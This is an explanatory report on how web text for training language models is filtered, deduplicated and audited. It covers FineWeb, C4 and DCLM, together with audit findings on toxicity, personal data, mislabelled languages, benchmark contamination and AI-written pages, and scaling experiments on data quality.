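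The FineWeb team found that removing more duplicates does not always improve training text. It first deduplicated across all 96 crawls, from newest to oldest, removing any page that a newer crawl already had. This cut the oldest crawls by as much as 90%. In the 2013 crawl, the surviving tenth was worse than the text that had been removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Pages that appear in many crawls are often the ones people keep online and link to, which may explain why the remaining text was so poor. The team then deduplicated each crawl separately and kept 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion. As a result, a page may appear in FineWeb once for every crawl that captured it.

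*Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, reports better results from keeping the oldest copy of a duplicated document than from keeping the newest or a random one.

### Whose taste a classifier follows

After the rules, many pipelines use a classifier, a small model that gives each page a quality score. Somebody has to show it what good text looks like. For GPT-3, OpenAI used WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of web books as its good examples and unfiltered Common Crawl as its bad ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, explains that the software did not simply keep the top scorers. It made a random draw for each page, and the formula in the paper works out to

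chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)⁻⁹

OpenAI always kept pages with the maximum score of 1. A page scoring 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, one scoring 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and one scoring 0 had a 0.2% chance. OpenAI gave low-scoring pages a chance because it wanted a few pages unlike its examples. Still, the classifier gave higher scores to pages that resembled what Reddit users had voted up, Wikipedia articles, and books that OpenAI has never named.

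Hugging Face researchers built FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token selection from FineWeb, by filtering pages for educational value. They used Llama 3, a large model from Meta, to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". They chose these levels to keep Llama 3 from favouring highly technical pages, and a page could score 5 only if it was free of "any non-educational or complex content". Running Llama 3 over all 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to predict these scores and kept pages that scored at least 3. FineWeb-Edu has more about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel.

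In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built DCLM, a test bed for comparing training corpora, and their own corpus, DCLM-Baseline. To filter the corpus, they trained a classifier to distinguish text that looks like answers to questions from ordinary filtered web pages, using equal numbers of each. The answer-like examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The researchers kept the top-scoring 10% of pages. Most of OpenHermes was written by GPT-4, so DCLM-Baseline favours human-written pages that resemble chatbot output.

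These filters' standard of quality therefore comes from Reddit voters, the people who wrote a prompt about schoolchildren, and GPT-4. Li and colleagues also tried Wikipedia and an imitation of OpenAI's mixture as examples of good text, and chose the combination that produced the best test scores. The FineWeb-Edu team set its threshold the same way. The people who wrote the tests, many of which resemble school exams, therefore had a large indirect influence on which web pages count as good. Readers had less influence, since Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited value in picking out useful training text.

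A classifier can also give a page a higher score for its style rather than its substance. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures) moved from rejection to acceptance. Some of the increase may be justified, since a tidier page is easier to learn from. But the researchers also asked students to score 100 pages by the original instructions, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points below the large model's. The researchers had picked pages on which restyling made the most difference, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

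DeepMind chose not to use a classifier of this kind for Gopher because it might favour one demographic group or erase dialects. The RefinedWeb team also avoided them and called its approach "neutral filtering". The rules used instead are not entirely neutral, since they favour features such as full sentences and long lines, but anyone can at least read a rule and see what it favours.

### Masking personal details

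The last step, removing personal information, is often minimal. For the public release of FineWeb, software searched for email addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, and replaced them. Both are easy to find because they have a fixed format. FineWeb's makers do not report removing names, home addresses or medical histories, which have no fixed format. Perełkiewicz and Poświata cite an analysis that found telephone numbers, bank account numbers and US social security numbers in C4 and the Pile. Pattern matching also cannot distinguish a private person's email address from a shop's contact address, so it removes both.

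### How much text survives

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several of these filters to the same random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, and measured what was left.

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Gopher's repetition rules | 45.3% |
| Stop words | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb-style pipeline | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% |

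The top three figures are each for a single filter, and the bottom two are for complete pipelines. If the three filters were independent, applying them all would leave 0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504, or 6.4%. The RefinedWeb-style pipeline applies all three and some others but leaves twice as much, so the filters must often reject the same pages. For example, a page in Turkish fails both the English filter and the check for English stop words.

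Most of the reduction to 2.1% comes from discarding text in other languages, regardless of its quality. DCLM-Baseline keeps about one in 13 of the English tokens. The RefinedWeb team's own count for its pipeline is similar to the one in the table, with a little over a tenth of the crawl left at the end, although the team counted documents in the early stages and tokens later.

Even keeping one in 13 is a severe selection, so it is wrong to call the corpora that developers make from Common Crawl "indiscriminate". The word fairly describes how Common Crawl collects pages, since its staff hardly look at content. Six scholars settled the categories of the Brown Corpus in a meeting. People shape a web corpus less directly. A few engineers choose thresholds and example texts, and software applies them to billions of pages that nobody reads.

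None of these filters checks whether an author agreed to the use of their text. FineWeb adopted a rule from C4 that deletes lines mentioning terms of use, because such lines are boilerplate. This rule could also delete a notice forbidding the use of a page for training while keeping the rest of the page.

### Repairing pages instead of discarding them

Since 2025, researchers have put much more effort into saving text that older pipelines threw away, partly because training text is scarce. Mohri and colleagues point out that DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens would be too few for a model with a trillion parameters, and they question whether the largest models need filters at all.

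The simplest way to repair a page is line by line. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) uses a language model to find the bad lines in a page and removes only those, so an article is no longer discarded because of one advertisement. Other systems have a model write a short list of edits, which ordinary software then carries out. This takes less computation than having the model regenerate the whole page, and it leaves the remaining words as the author wrote them.

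ReScraper, from Carnegie Mellon University, combines all of these steps in one small model with 0.6 billion parameters. It receives all the visible text of a page, including menus, with the lines numbered. It first lists the lines that are not main content, then keeps the page as it is, edits it, deletes it or rewrites it. The researchers trained it on the output of three other models, one each for extracting, cleaning and rewriting text. From 17.7 billion tokens of English web text, it produced 7.4 billion, compared with 5.1 billion for C4's rules and 7.0 billion for RefinedWeb's. Its selection differs from RefinedWeb's, and models trained on it scored somewhat better.

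In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues at Amazon (2026) started with a web corpus sorted into 200 grades by a single quality score. Production models mainly use the top grade. The researchers left the text unchanged and labelled pages in the lower grades for separate traits, including how quickly the information goes out of date. Models trained on lower-grade pages with lasting information were better at reasoning and programming than models trained on the unfiltered top grade. But news and editorials made up 88.9% of the most time-sensitive pages, so a developer who keeps only lasting information discards most journalism. Keeping only pages with no ties to a particular place or culture slightly hurt results on a broad knowledge test, which includes law and regional history.

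Rewriting changes the text most, because a model produces a new version of a badly written page. This preserves the information but can introduce errors, and it adds sentences to the corpus that no person wrote. ReScraper was trained to rewrite only pages that it would otherwise delete and that have some educational value. Its training examples of such pages had to score at least 1 on the FineWeb-Edu classifier, so the prompt about schoolchildren also influences which pages are rewritten instead of deleted.

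## What audits found inside web corpora

A paper about a filtering pipeline describes what the software was meant to remove, but finding out what it left in requires examining the corpus. Since 2021, several teams have done this for public corpora. Some ran software over every document, others ran it over a random sample, and one team recruited volunteers to read about a hundred lines in each of 205 collections.

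### Where C4's text came from

Running Google's software for rebuilding C4 cost thousands of dollars, so Jesse Dodge and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI did it once and put the result online. Their paper, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, ranked the websites in C4 by number of tokens. Google's patent search site came first, and another patent site was in the top ten. The top 25 also included Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Al Jazeera, several publishers of free scientific papers and the investment site Fool.com.

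Even sites high on this list supply only a small share of C4. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) ran sixteen analyses on ten public corpora and counted 15.7 million domains in C4, each supplying less than 0.05% of the pages. The US military text that Dodge's team singled out comes to 33.9 million tokens, about 0.02% of the corpus.

The patents in C4 matter mostly because some were machine-translated, which means the corpus contained machine-written English more than three years before ChatGPT. Of roughly 90,000 patents on Google's site, just over a tenth came from patent offices that require a language other than English, and Google translates such patents by machine. That share is an upper limit on the machine-translated patents, since many offices also accept a translation from the applicant. Some older patents also had to be read from scanned pages by software,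 which adds spelling errors and drops words.

Dodge and colleagues also looked up where 175,000 of the pages were hosted. The United States hosted 51.3% of them. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting location is a poor guide to where a page was written, because a Nigerian newspaper, for example, may well rent a server abroad. The imbalance in authorship is therefore probably smaller.

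### Duplicates

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues searched four corpora for repeated text. To find near-duplicates, they used MinHash with the settings RefinedWeb later adopted, then kept a match only if changing less than a fifth of the tokens would turn one text into the other. They also looked for identical passages of at least 50 tokens.

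| Corpus | Source | Near-duplicate examples | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealNews | News sites in Common Crawl | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | Sentences from news sites, 2013 | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| C4 | Common Crawl | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| Wiki-40B, English part | Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The One Billion Word Benchmark, which researchers used for years to compare language models, had more near-duplicates than C4. It had fewer repeated passages of 50 tokens, but mainly because it consists of single sentences, nine in ten of which are shorter than that. The two corpora are therefore hard to rank, but duplication was clearly a problem before researchers began using Common Crawl. More than a third of the files in BookCorpus were also copies. RealNews, though professionally written, had the most duplication because many news sites run the same article.

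In C4, most near-duplicates came from templates. One advertisement for flights from Halifax to Basel matched another for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik except for the places, dates and number of flights. The largest group of near-duplicates had 250,933 members. A 61-word passage about wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times. C4's own deduplication rule had not removed it, presumably because the rule compared spans of three sentences and the passage has only two sentences.

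Elazar and colleagues counted only documents that were identical in full. They found none in C4 and hardly any in mC4-en, the English part of C4's multilingual successor. But 38% of the documents in OSCAR had an exact copy, as did 49% in RedPajama, a public imitation of the first Llama model's training data. The figure for the Pile was 66%, largely because its creators deliberately repeated some sources. OSCAR's most common document, a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, occurred 1.8 million times.

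All of these corpora draw at least partly on the web, so the differences come mostly from how much their makers cleaned them. Newer corpora also contain duplicates, sometimes by choice. FineWeb keeps copies of a page from different crawls because the text that remained after removing them was worse.

### Hate speech and sexual content

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) sampled a random 1% of the files in a crawl from late 2020, leaving 5.8 million pages after language filtering. They ran three hate speech detectors on these pages. A neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.24%, and a simpler statistical classifier flagged 4.02%. A list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38%, counting only pages with at least three matches.

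The totals are similar, but the detectors flagged different kinds of page. The word list caught racial slurs, the statistical classifier also caught debates about racial supremacy, and many of the neural network's hits were pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. The result also depends heavily on the cut-off. On the word list, 17.78% of pages count as hateful if one match is enough, but 1.16% do if ten are required. For sexual content, the same change lowers the share from 2.36% to 0.73%. The paper gives no error rates for the detectors on web pages, so the estimate can't be much more precise than "a few per cent".

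Luccioni and Viviano then tested a common quality filter, which scores each page by how well a model trained on text such as Wikipedia predicts it. They divided the pages into three equal groups by score. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 1.98% of the worst group and 0.08% of the best. The neural network flagged hate speech in 5.66% of the worst group and 5.77% of the best. Filtering by this score therefore removes a lot of pornography but doesn't lower the share of hate speech, which can be fluently written.

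These figures describe the raw crawl. Elazar and colleagues examined finished corpora with a classifier that judged one sentence at a time, and they counted a document as toxic if any sentence was. By this measure, 5.75% of documents in C4 and 10.3% in RedPajama were toxic. OpenWebText had the highest share, 16.47%. It is a public imitation of the corpus behind GPT-2, made up of pages that Reddit users had voted up.

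That comparison is unfair to OpenWebText, because its typical document is nearly three times as long as C4's and a longer document has more chances to trip the classifier. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 500. It will then flag a harmless document of n sentences with probability

1 − 0.998ⁿ

which is 2% for ten sentences and 33% for 200. Length probably also helps to explain an odd result from the team's second method, a list of offensive words. Its highest score, 17%, went to a corpus of academic papers.

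### What C4's blocklist removed

C4 scored 0.01% on the same list because Google had already dropped every page containing a word on a public list of obscenities compiled by others. The sentence classifier still flagged 5.75% of the remaining pages. The blocklist also had a drawback, which Dodge and colleagues measured by building a second version of C4 without it.

The blocklist used to filter C4 was originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes the word "sex". Filtering with it removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 7.6%, but 21% of the tokens, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge's team sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

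Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be missing than pages that mentioned a race or religion. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages they read did contain the sort of material Google wanted to exclude, so the list was crude but still useful.

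The team also estimated which variety of English each page used, with a statistical model built from 60 million tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The gap is too wide to dismiss, even though tweets differ from web pages and the model may have misclassified many pages.

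In the finished corpus, only 0.07% of documents were in African American English. The blocklist explains only part of this scarcity. If it removed 42% of such documents and left 0.07% of 365 million, there were about 440,000 beforehand, or 0.11% of the unblocked version. Most of the scarcity arose elsewhere, in what people publish on websites, what the crawler fetches, what the other filters keep, or what a dialect model built on tweets can recognise.

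Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web corpora. Some later developers, including the RefinedWeb team, reached a similar view. C4 has not changed, so anyone who trains on it today still gets the gaps its blocklist left.

### Personal details

Elazar and colleagues searched all ten corpora for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They then read up to 100 matches of each kind from each corpus and scaled down the totals to allow for false matches.

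| Corpus | Email addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 7.6 million | 19.7 million | 0.8 million |
| The Pile | 19.8 million | 38 million | 4 million |
| RedPajama | 35.2 million | 70.2 million | 1.1 million |
| mC4-en | 201 million | 4 billion | 97.8 million |

The figure for mC4-en is about one phone number per document. It is one of the less reliable figures, because a third of the matches the researchers checked were false, including one that was a computer's memory size. But the search pattern fits ten-digit North American numbers, so it misses most of the world's phone numbers. It also cannot distinguish a private mobile number from a shop's number.

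The finding about phone numbers probably still applies to newer corpora. FineWeb's makers mask email and IP addresses but not phone numbers, which were the most common of the three in most of the corpora that Elazar's team searched.

### Collections in smaller languages

The audits above all dealt with English text. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked other languages by having 51 volunteers, who between them knew about 70 languages, read random samples of about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. Where nobody knew a language, volunteers used dictionaries and web searches. The volunteers marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all, and for translated pairs they also marked wrong translations.

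The volunteers found no correct lines in 15 of the collections, and fewer than half the lines were correct in 87. A sample of 100 lines is small, but it is enough to identify collections with almost no correct text. If 3% of a collection's lines were correct, the chance of drawing 100 incorrect lines in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Much of the text labelled Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana, and much of the text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda. In another dataset, the text labelled Zambian sign language was English, perhaps because it came from pages with videos that included a sign language interpreter.

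Developers had overlooked these problems because they judged the datasets by their overall averages. When each language counts equally, 72% of mC4's lines were correct. Weighting by amount of text raises the figure to 93%, because more than 63% of the sentences are in eight large European languages, where almost all the text is correct. For OSCAR, the two figures are 87% and 99%. The volunteers concentrated on the smallest collections, so the equal-weight figures understate the quality of the average language.

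WikiMatrix had the lowest score, with only 24% of its sentence pairs correct, even though its text came from Wikipedia rather than a general web crawl. The software that matched sentences across Wikipedia's language editions was unreliable. For example, it paired two well-written sentences with different meanings, an English one naming Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister and a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands.

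Better language detection helps only partly. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied a stronger detector to one set of Lingala translations, the correct share rose from 8% to 80%, but the set shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000 and lost half of its good ones. Later projects have tried warning labels instead. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, marks documents in which at least 10% of the characters are in a script that doesn't match the language label. It also marks religious pages, because nearly all the web text in some minority languages is religious. A year later, FineWeb2 had the same language-detection problem, with English words among its stop words for some languages.

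### Test questions in the training text

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If the training text contains the questions and answers, a good score may reflect memory rather than ability. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for word-for-word matches with benchmark text. They found 15.5% of the reference summaries from XSum, a test of summarising news stories in one sentence, because the test's makers had taken both stories and summaries from the web. In another test, a model must decide whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions, which is less serious because the sentence alone does not reveal the answer.

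Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for 82 test sets and counted an item as present if all parts of the question were in the same document. Only 15 of the sets had at least 5% of their items in any one corpus. RedPajama was the worst affected, containing every item of one reasoning test and 67% of another, while C4 contained 0.6% and 0.2% of them, respectively. This is probably because RedPajama includes files from the code-sharing site GitHub, where people upload test sets. Dodge's team had found many tests on GitHub but no sign that those uploads had reached Common Crawl. The exact rates matter little today because most of these tests are too old to distinguish between strong models, but any test that someone posts online can enter a later corpus in the same way.

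### Are these corpora too large to document?

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that the size of web corpora was itself a problem. They wrote that an enormous corpus can still mostly reflect the people who write most online. If it is too large for its makers to document, nobody knows which prejudices and abuses it contains, and the people it harms have no way to object or trace the cause. They recommended that developers budget for documentation and collect only as much text as they could document. Collecting more, they wrote, creates "documentation debt", a phrase that Bandy and Vincent borrowed for BookCorpus.

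Bender and her colleagues were largely right that a large corpus is not necessarily a diverse one. Scale can widen coverage. The Brown Corpus held only American English printed in 1961, while OSCAR covers 166 languages. But Kreutzer's volunteers showed that a corpus can list a language without having any usable text in it. Only 0.07% of C4 is in African American English, which suggests that size does little for people who are scarce on the web.

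The stronger reply is that software can now search a whole corpus, so even a large one can be documented after it is built. Elazar and colleagues built tools that can count words and patterns across 35 terabytes of text on a single large server, with a separate index for searching. Dolma's developers used the results while building their open corpus of three trillion tokens, and found mistakes in their deduplication software.

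Such tools find only what someone thinks to look for and can describe to a computer. Phone numbers are easy to describe, but prejudice in polite language is hard. Kreutzer's team found the worst cases in its audit by having people read samples, sometimes for less than two minutes each.

Neither method works on a corpus that its developer keeps private, and access is now the main obstacle to audits. BookCorpus went undocumented for years even though it was tiny by current standards, while outsiders have searched every page of the much larger C4. Developers have disclosed less since 2023, so Bender's worry about harm that nobody can trace applies most to the most widely used models.

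### From a fault in the text to a fault in the model

Faults that an audit finds in a corpus do not necessarily appear in a model trained on it. The model may learn little from a rare kind of page, and developers train it further after pretraining, partly to suppress bad behaviour. A model can also combine harmless passages into something harmful.

Dodge and colleagues tried to connect bias in C4 to bias in a model trained on it. They took a question-answering model derived from T5, which was pretrained on C4, and gave it 294,000 questions that made it choose between people from two ethnic groups, for example by asking which of two women was a bad driver. "Jewish" was among the groups the model favoured most, and "Arab" was among those it favoured least. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's *New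 York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The results are consistent with the model learning its bias from C4, but the researchers say they have not shown a cause. They compared one model with one corpus, and later training could also have produced the bias.

For 21 languages, Kreutzer's team compared the share of correct lines with the performance of a translation model trained partly on two of the faulty datasets. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.44. It was 0.66 for the amount of text and 0.73 for the estimated number of good sentences, which combines both measures. Quality therefore seems to matter, though less than quantity. But languages with little text also tend to have bad text, and 21 cases are too few to separate the effects with much confidence.

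### AI-generated text in recent crawls

The newest audits measure text that AI wrote or edited, which hardly existed on the web when Google built C4. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026 for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that 24% of the pages in the latest crawl contain such text, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

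Programs that detect AI text make mistakes in both directions, so the researchers had to correct for them. In the simplest version of the correction, a detector catches a share s of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share e of the human ones. If the true share of AI pages is p, the share it flags is

f = p × s + (1 − p) × e

and therefore

p = (f − e) ÷ (s − e).

On pages entirely in English, Visokay and colleagues' main detector had a false positive rate of 4.5%, and on test sets with known authorship it caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English. If it flagged 25% of such pages, the true share would be (25 − 4.5) ÷ (72.5 − 4.5), or about 30%. Their own model is more elaborate, combining two detectors and letting the error rates vary with the kind of page. They measured the false positive rate on crawls from before 2022, where they treat every flag as a mistake. As a check, they ran a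 more accurate commercial detector on 20,100 of those pages, and it flagged two.

| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites with the best-connected domains | 11.6% |
| Sites with the least-connected domains | 27.5% |

The figure for non-English pages is the least reliable. The detector caught only 36% of AI text in languages other than English, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages the researchers had no test data for.

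In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used a version of the same detector and got a much lower estimate. Of the 10,000 English pages they sampled from July 2026, 10% showed clear signs of AI authorship. They did not correct for the detector's errors, but this explains only a little of the difference. With an e of about 1%, roughly the rate they saw before ChatGPT, and the same 72.5% for s, the formula turns 10% into 12.6%. Other differences in method probably account for much of the rest. Visokay's team excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and removed menus, while Bestvater's team ran the detector on all the text on the page. The two teams also used different cut-offs for classifying text as AI. Both found a steep rise in AI text and far less of it on government and university sites, so the rise is more certain than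 the exact share of AI text.

In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. According to its methodology notes, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that software can read, and those pages may not be typical.

Both teams measured the crawl before any filtering, so the share of AI text in a finished training corpus could be higher or lower. Favouring well-connected sites would reduce it, while filtering with a classifier like the one behind DCLM-Baseline, which scores pages higher when they resemble answers written by GPT-4, could increase it.

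It is also unclear how much worse AI text makes the web. A third team, Dolezal and colleagues, used pages from the Internet Archive to estimate that 35% of newly published websites contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text by mid-2025. According to their abstract, reposted in DrWeb's Domain's *New Research* (2026), they found no statistically significant evidence that the increase had reduced factual accuracy or variety of style online. They could have missed a modest decline. Developers who want to avoid the risk can use crawls from before 2023, which contain very little AI text, but they lose everything people have written since.

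## Training experiments on filtering and scale

Audits can count the faults in a corpus, but measuring how much those faults affect a model requires training experiments. Nearly all of these experiments use models much smaller than commercial ones, because few organisations could afford to repeat a full-size run with a different corpus.

People use the results to support three claims that are easy to confuse: more text makes a better model, better text makes a better model, and text quality matters less as computing power grows. All three could be true, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others. A larger corpus can produce a better model even if the extra text is poor, and a filter that helps a small model may not help a large one.

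### How loss falls with size

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and between 5 and 400 billion tokens of text:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model reads. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited text. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) quotes one set of fitted values: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

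For a model with a billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58.

Doubling the text cuts the last term from 0.54 to 0.44, and doubling it again cuts it to 0.36. Each doubling reduces the term by about 18%, so halving it takes roughly 12 times as much text. More text alone cannot bring this model's loss below 2.04, because the other two terms do not change, so a lower loss would require a bigger model.

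D is only a count of tokens, and a page of *Pride and Prejudice* adds as much to it as a page of advertisements. Subramanyam and colleagues therefore added a quality score Q, which is 1 for clean text and lower for damaged text:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/(Dᵇ × Qᵍ)

To estimate the new exponent g, the researchers took samples of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens from C4 and damaged up to half of the documents in each sample by replacing half of each damaged document's tokens with random ones. Q was the share of documents left intact. From 63 training runs, they estimated b at 0.396 and g at 0.401.

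They take a value of g below 1 to mean that models tolerate damaged text well. For this experiment that seems to be a misreading, because the formula also raises D to a power below 1. Since b and g are almost equal, the last term depends on D × Q, which is the amount of undamaged text. Damaging half the documents therefore had about the same effect as deleting them.

Damaged text was more useful in their translation experiment, where the exponents were 0.250 and 0.173, which makes a half-damaged corpus worth about 62% of a clean one. The researchers blanked out words in that experiment instead of replacing them, so the remaining words could still be of some use. Both results come from artificial damage and one model size per task, and real web junk, such as a template repeated 60,000 times, may behave differently.

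### Crawled text against chosen text

In *A Warm Start and a Clean Crawled Corpus* (2022), Snæbjarnarson, Símonarson and colleagues made an early direct comparison of curated and crawled text by training language models for Icelandic, a small language. The curated text was the Icelandic Gigaword Corpus, at 8.2 gigabytes. The crawled text was 4.9 gigabytes that they extracted from Icelandic websites in Common Crawl and then cleaned. They tested the models on tasks such as labelling parts of speech, finding names and detecting grammatical errors.

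Models trained on the crawled text roughly matched the best available results, even though there was less of it. This mattered for languages with no national corpus. But these were BERT-type models, which analyse sentences rather than write them, and the tests mostly covered grammar, so they were unlikely to reveal a lack of factual knowledge.

In 2023, the RefinedWeb paper claimed that web pages alone were enough to train a good model. Most developers had assumed that a model also needed books, papers and encyclopedias, as in GPT-3 and the Pile. The paper compared models of the same size trained on different corpora, using their average scores on a set of common-sense and reading tests. With a billion parameters and 27 billion tokens, the model trained on the Pile scored 53.4%, the one trained on C4 scored 55.7% and the one trained on RefinedWeb scored 56.2%. With 3 billion parameters and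 60 billion tokens, the scores were 57.9%, 59.6% and 59.8%, in the same order.

Web text beat the Pile, the best-known curated corpus. C4, which was filtered with crude rules about punctuation and curly brackets, beat it by nearly as much. Intermediate steps in the same experiment help explain why. At the billion-parameter size, English pages with no further filtering scored 52.7%, a little below the Pile. The filtering rules raised this to 54.3%, and deduplication raised it to 56.2%, so removing copies helped at least as much as removing bad pages. Deduplicating other corpora, including the Pile, improved their results as well.

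The Pile was partly Common Crawl and contained many duplicates, so the experiment compared a very thoroughly cleaned web corpus with a less thoroughly cleaned mixture, which somewhat weakens the case against curation. The experiment still showed that a developer could do without the mixture, at least for tests of this kind, which include little specialist knowledge.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version, trained it further on questions and answers, and tested it on 27 sets of questions.

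| Source removed | Share of text removed | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4% |
| Medical papers | 15% | −1.2% |
| Legal text | 9% | −0.6% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1% |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2% |
| Social media and dialogue | 1% | +0.4% |

Common Crawl mattered most, as the RefinedWeb team would have predicted. This was true even for academic questions, where removing the crawl lowered scores by 5.9% and removing the academic papers raised them by 2.2%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the web covers so many subjects that it already contains much academic knowledge.

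Removing the books hurt performance surprisingly badly, more than half as much as removing the crawl, even though the books contained only a quarter as much text. Each book token was therefore about twice as useful as a crawl token. This part of the Pile included Books3, the pirated collection, so some of the text with the weakest claim to permission was also some of the most useful. The researchers recommended that developers collect more books and more varied web text.

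The smaller figures in the table are not reliable, because the researchers trained only one model per version and some of the detailed results are erratic. For example, removing Wikipedia raised scores on one group of questions by 7.2%. The losses from removing the crawl and the books are larger and more consistent.

Longpre and colleagues also measured how much using old training text lowers performance. They trained models on versions of C4 built from crawls ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. Each year between the training text and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after further training on text from the test's year. Scores fell faster when the test was newer than the training text. A model trained only on crawls from before ChatGPT therefore does worse on current text each year.

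### What quality filters added

Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality classifier that Google had used for its own models, which rates pages highly if they resemble Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. When they removed the lowest-rated 9% of C4, average scores on questions rose by 2.5%. Removing more than half of the corpus still raised scores by 0.7% compared with no filtering. As a check, they removed about a quarter of the corpus, starting with the highest-rated pages, and scores fell by 3.1%.

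These results support the claim that better text helps, because the filtered models performed better despite training on less text. They also show that the classifier measured quality rather narrowly. Performance on questions about books fell at every level of filtering, by as much as 6.7%, although the classifier was supposed to favour text that resembled books. Performance on medical and academic questions improved the most with the mildest filter, although the classifier gave medical and academic writing low scores. No simple description of the text predicted which questions would benefit from filtering.

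By 2024 filters had improved a great deal. Hugging Face compared its FineWeb dataset with FineWeb-Edu, a subset filtered for educational value, by training a separate model of just under 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each. FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to astronomy, from 33% to 37%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over chance grew by half, from 8 points to 12. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. A stricter threshold raised scores on such exams further but lowered them on tests of everyday common sense, roughly what one would expect from a filter that selects educational material.

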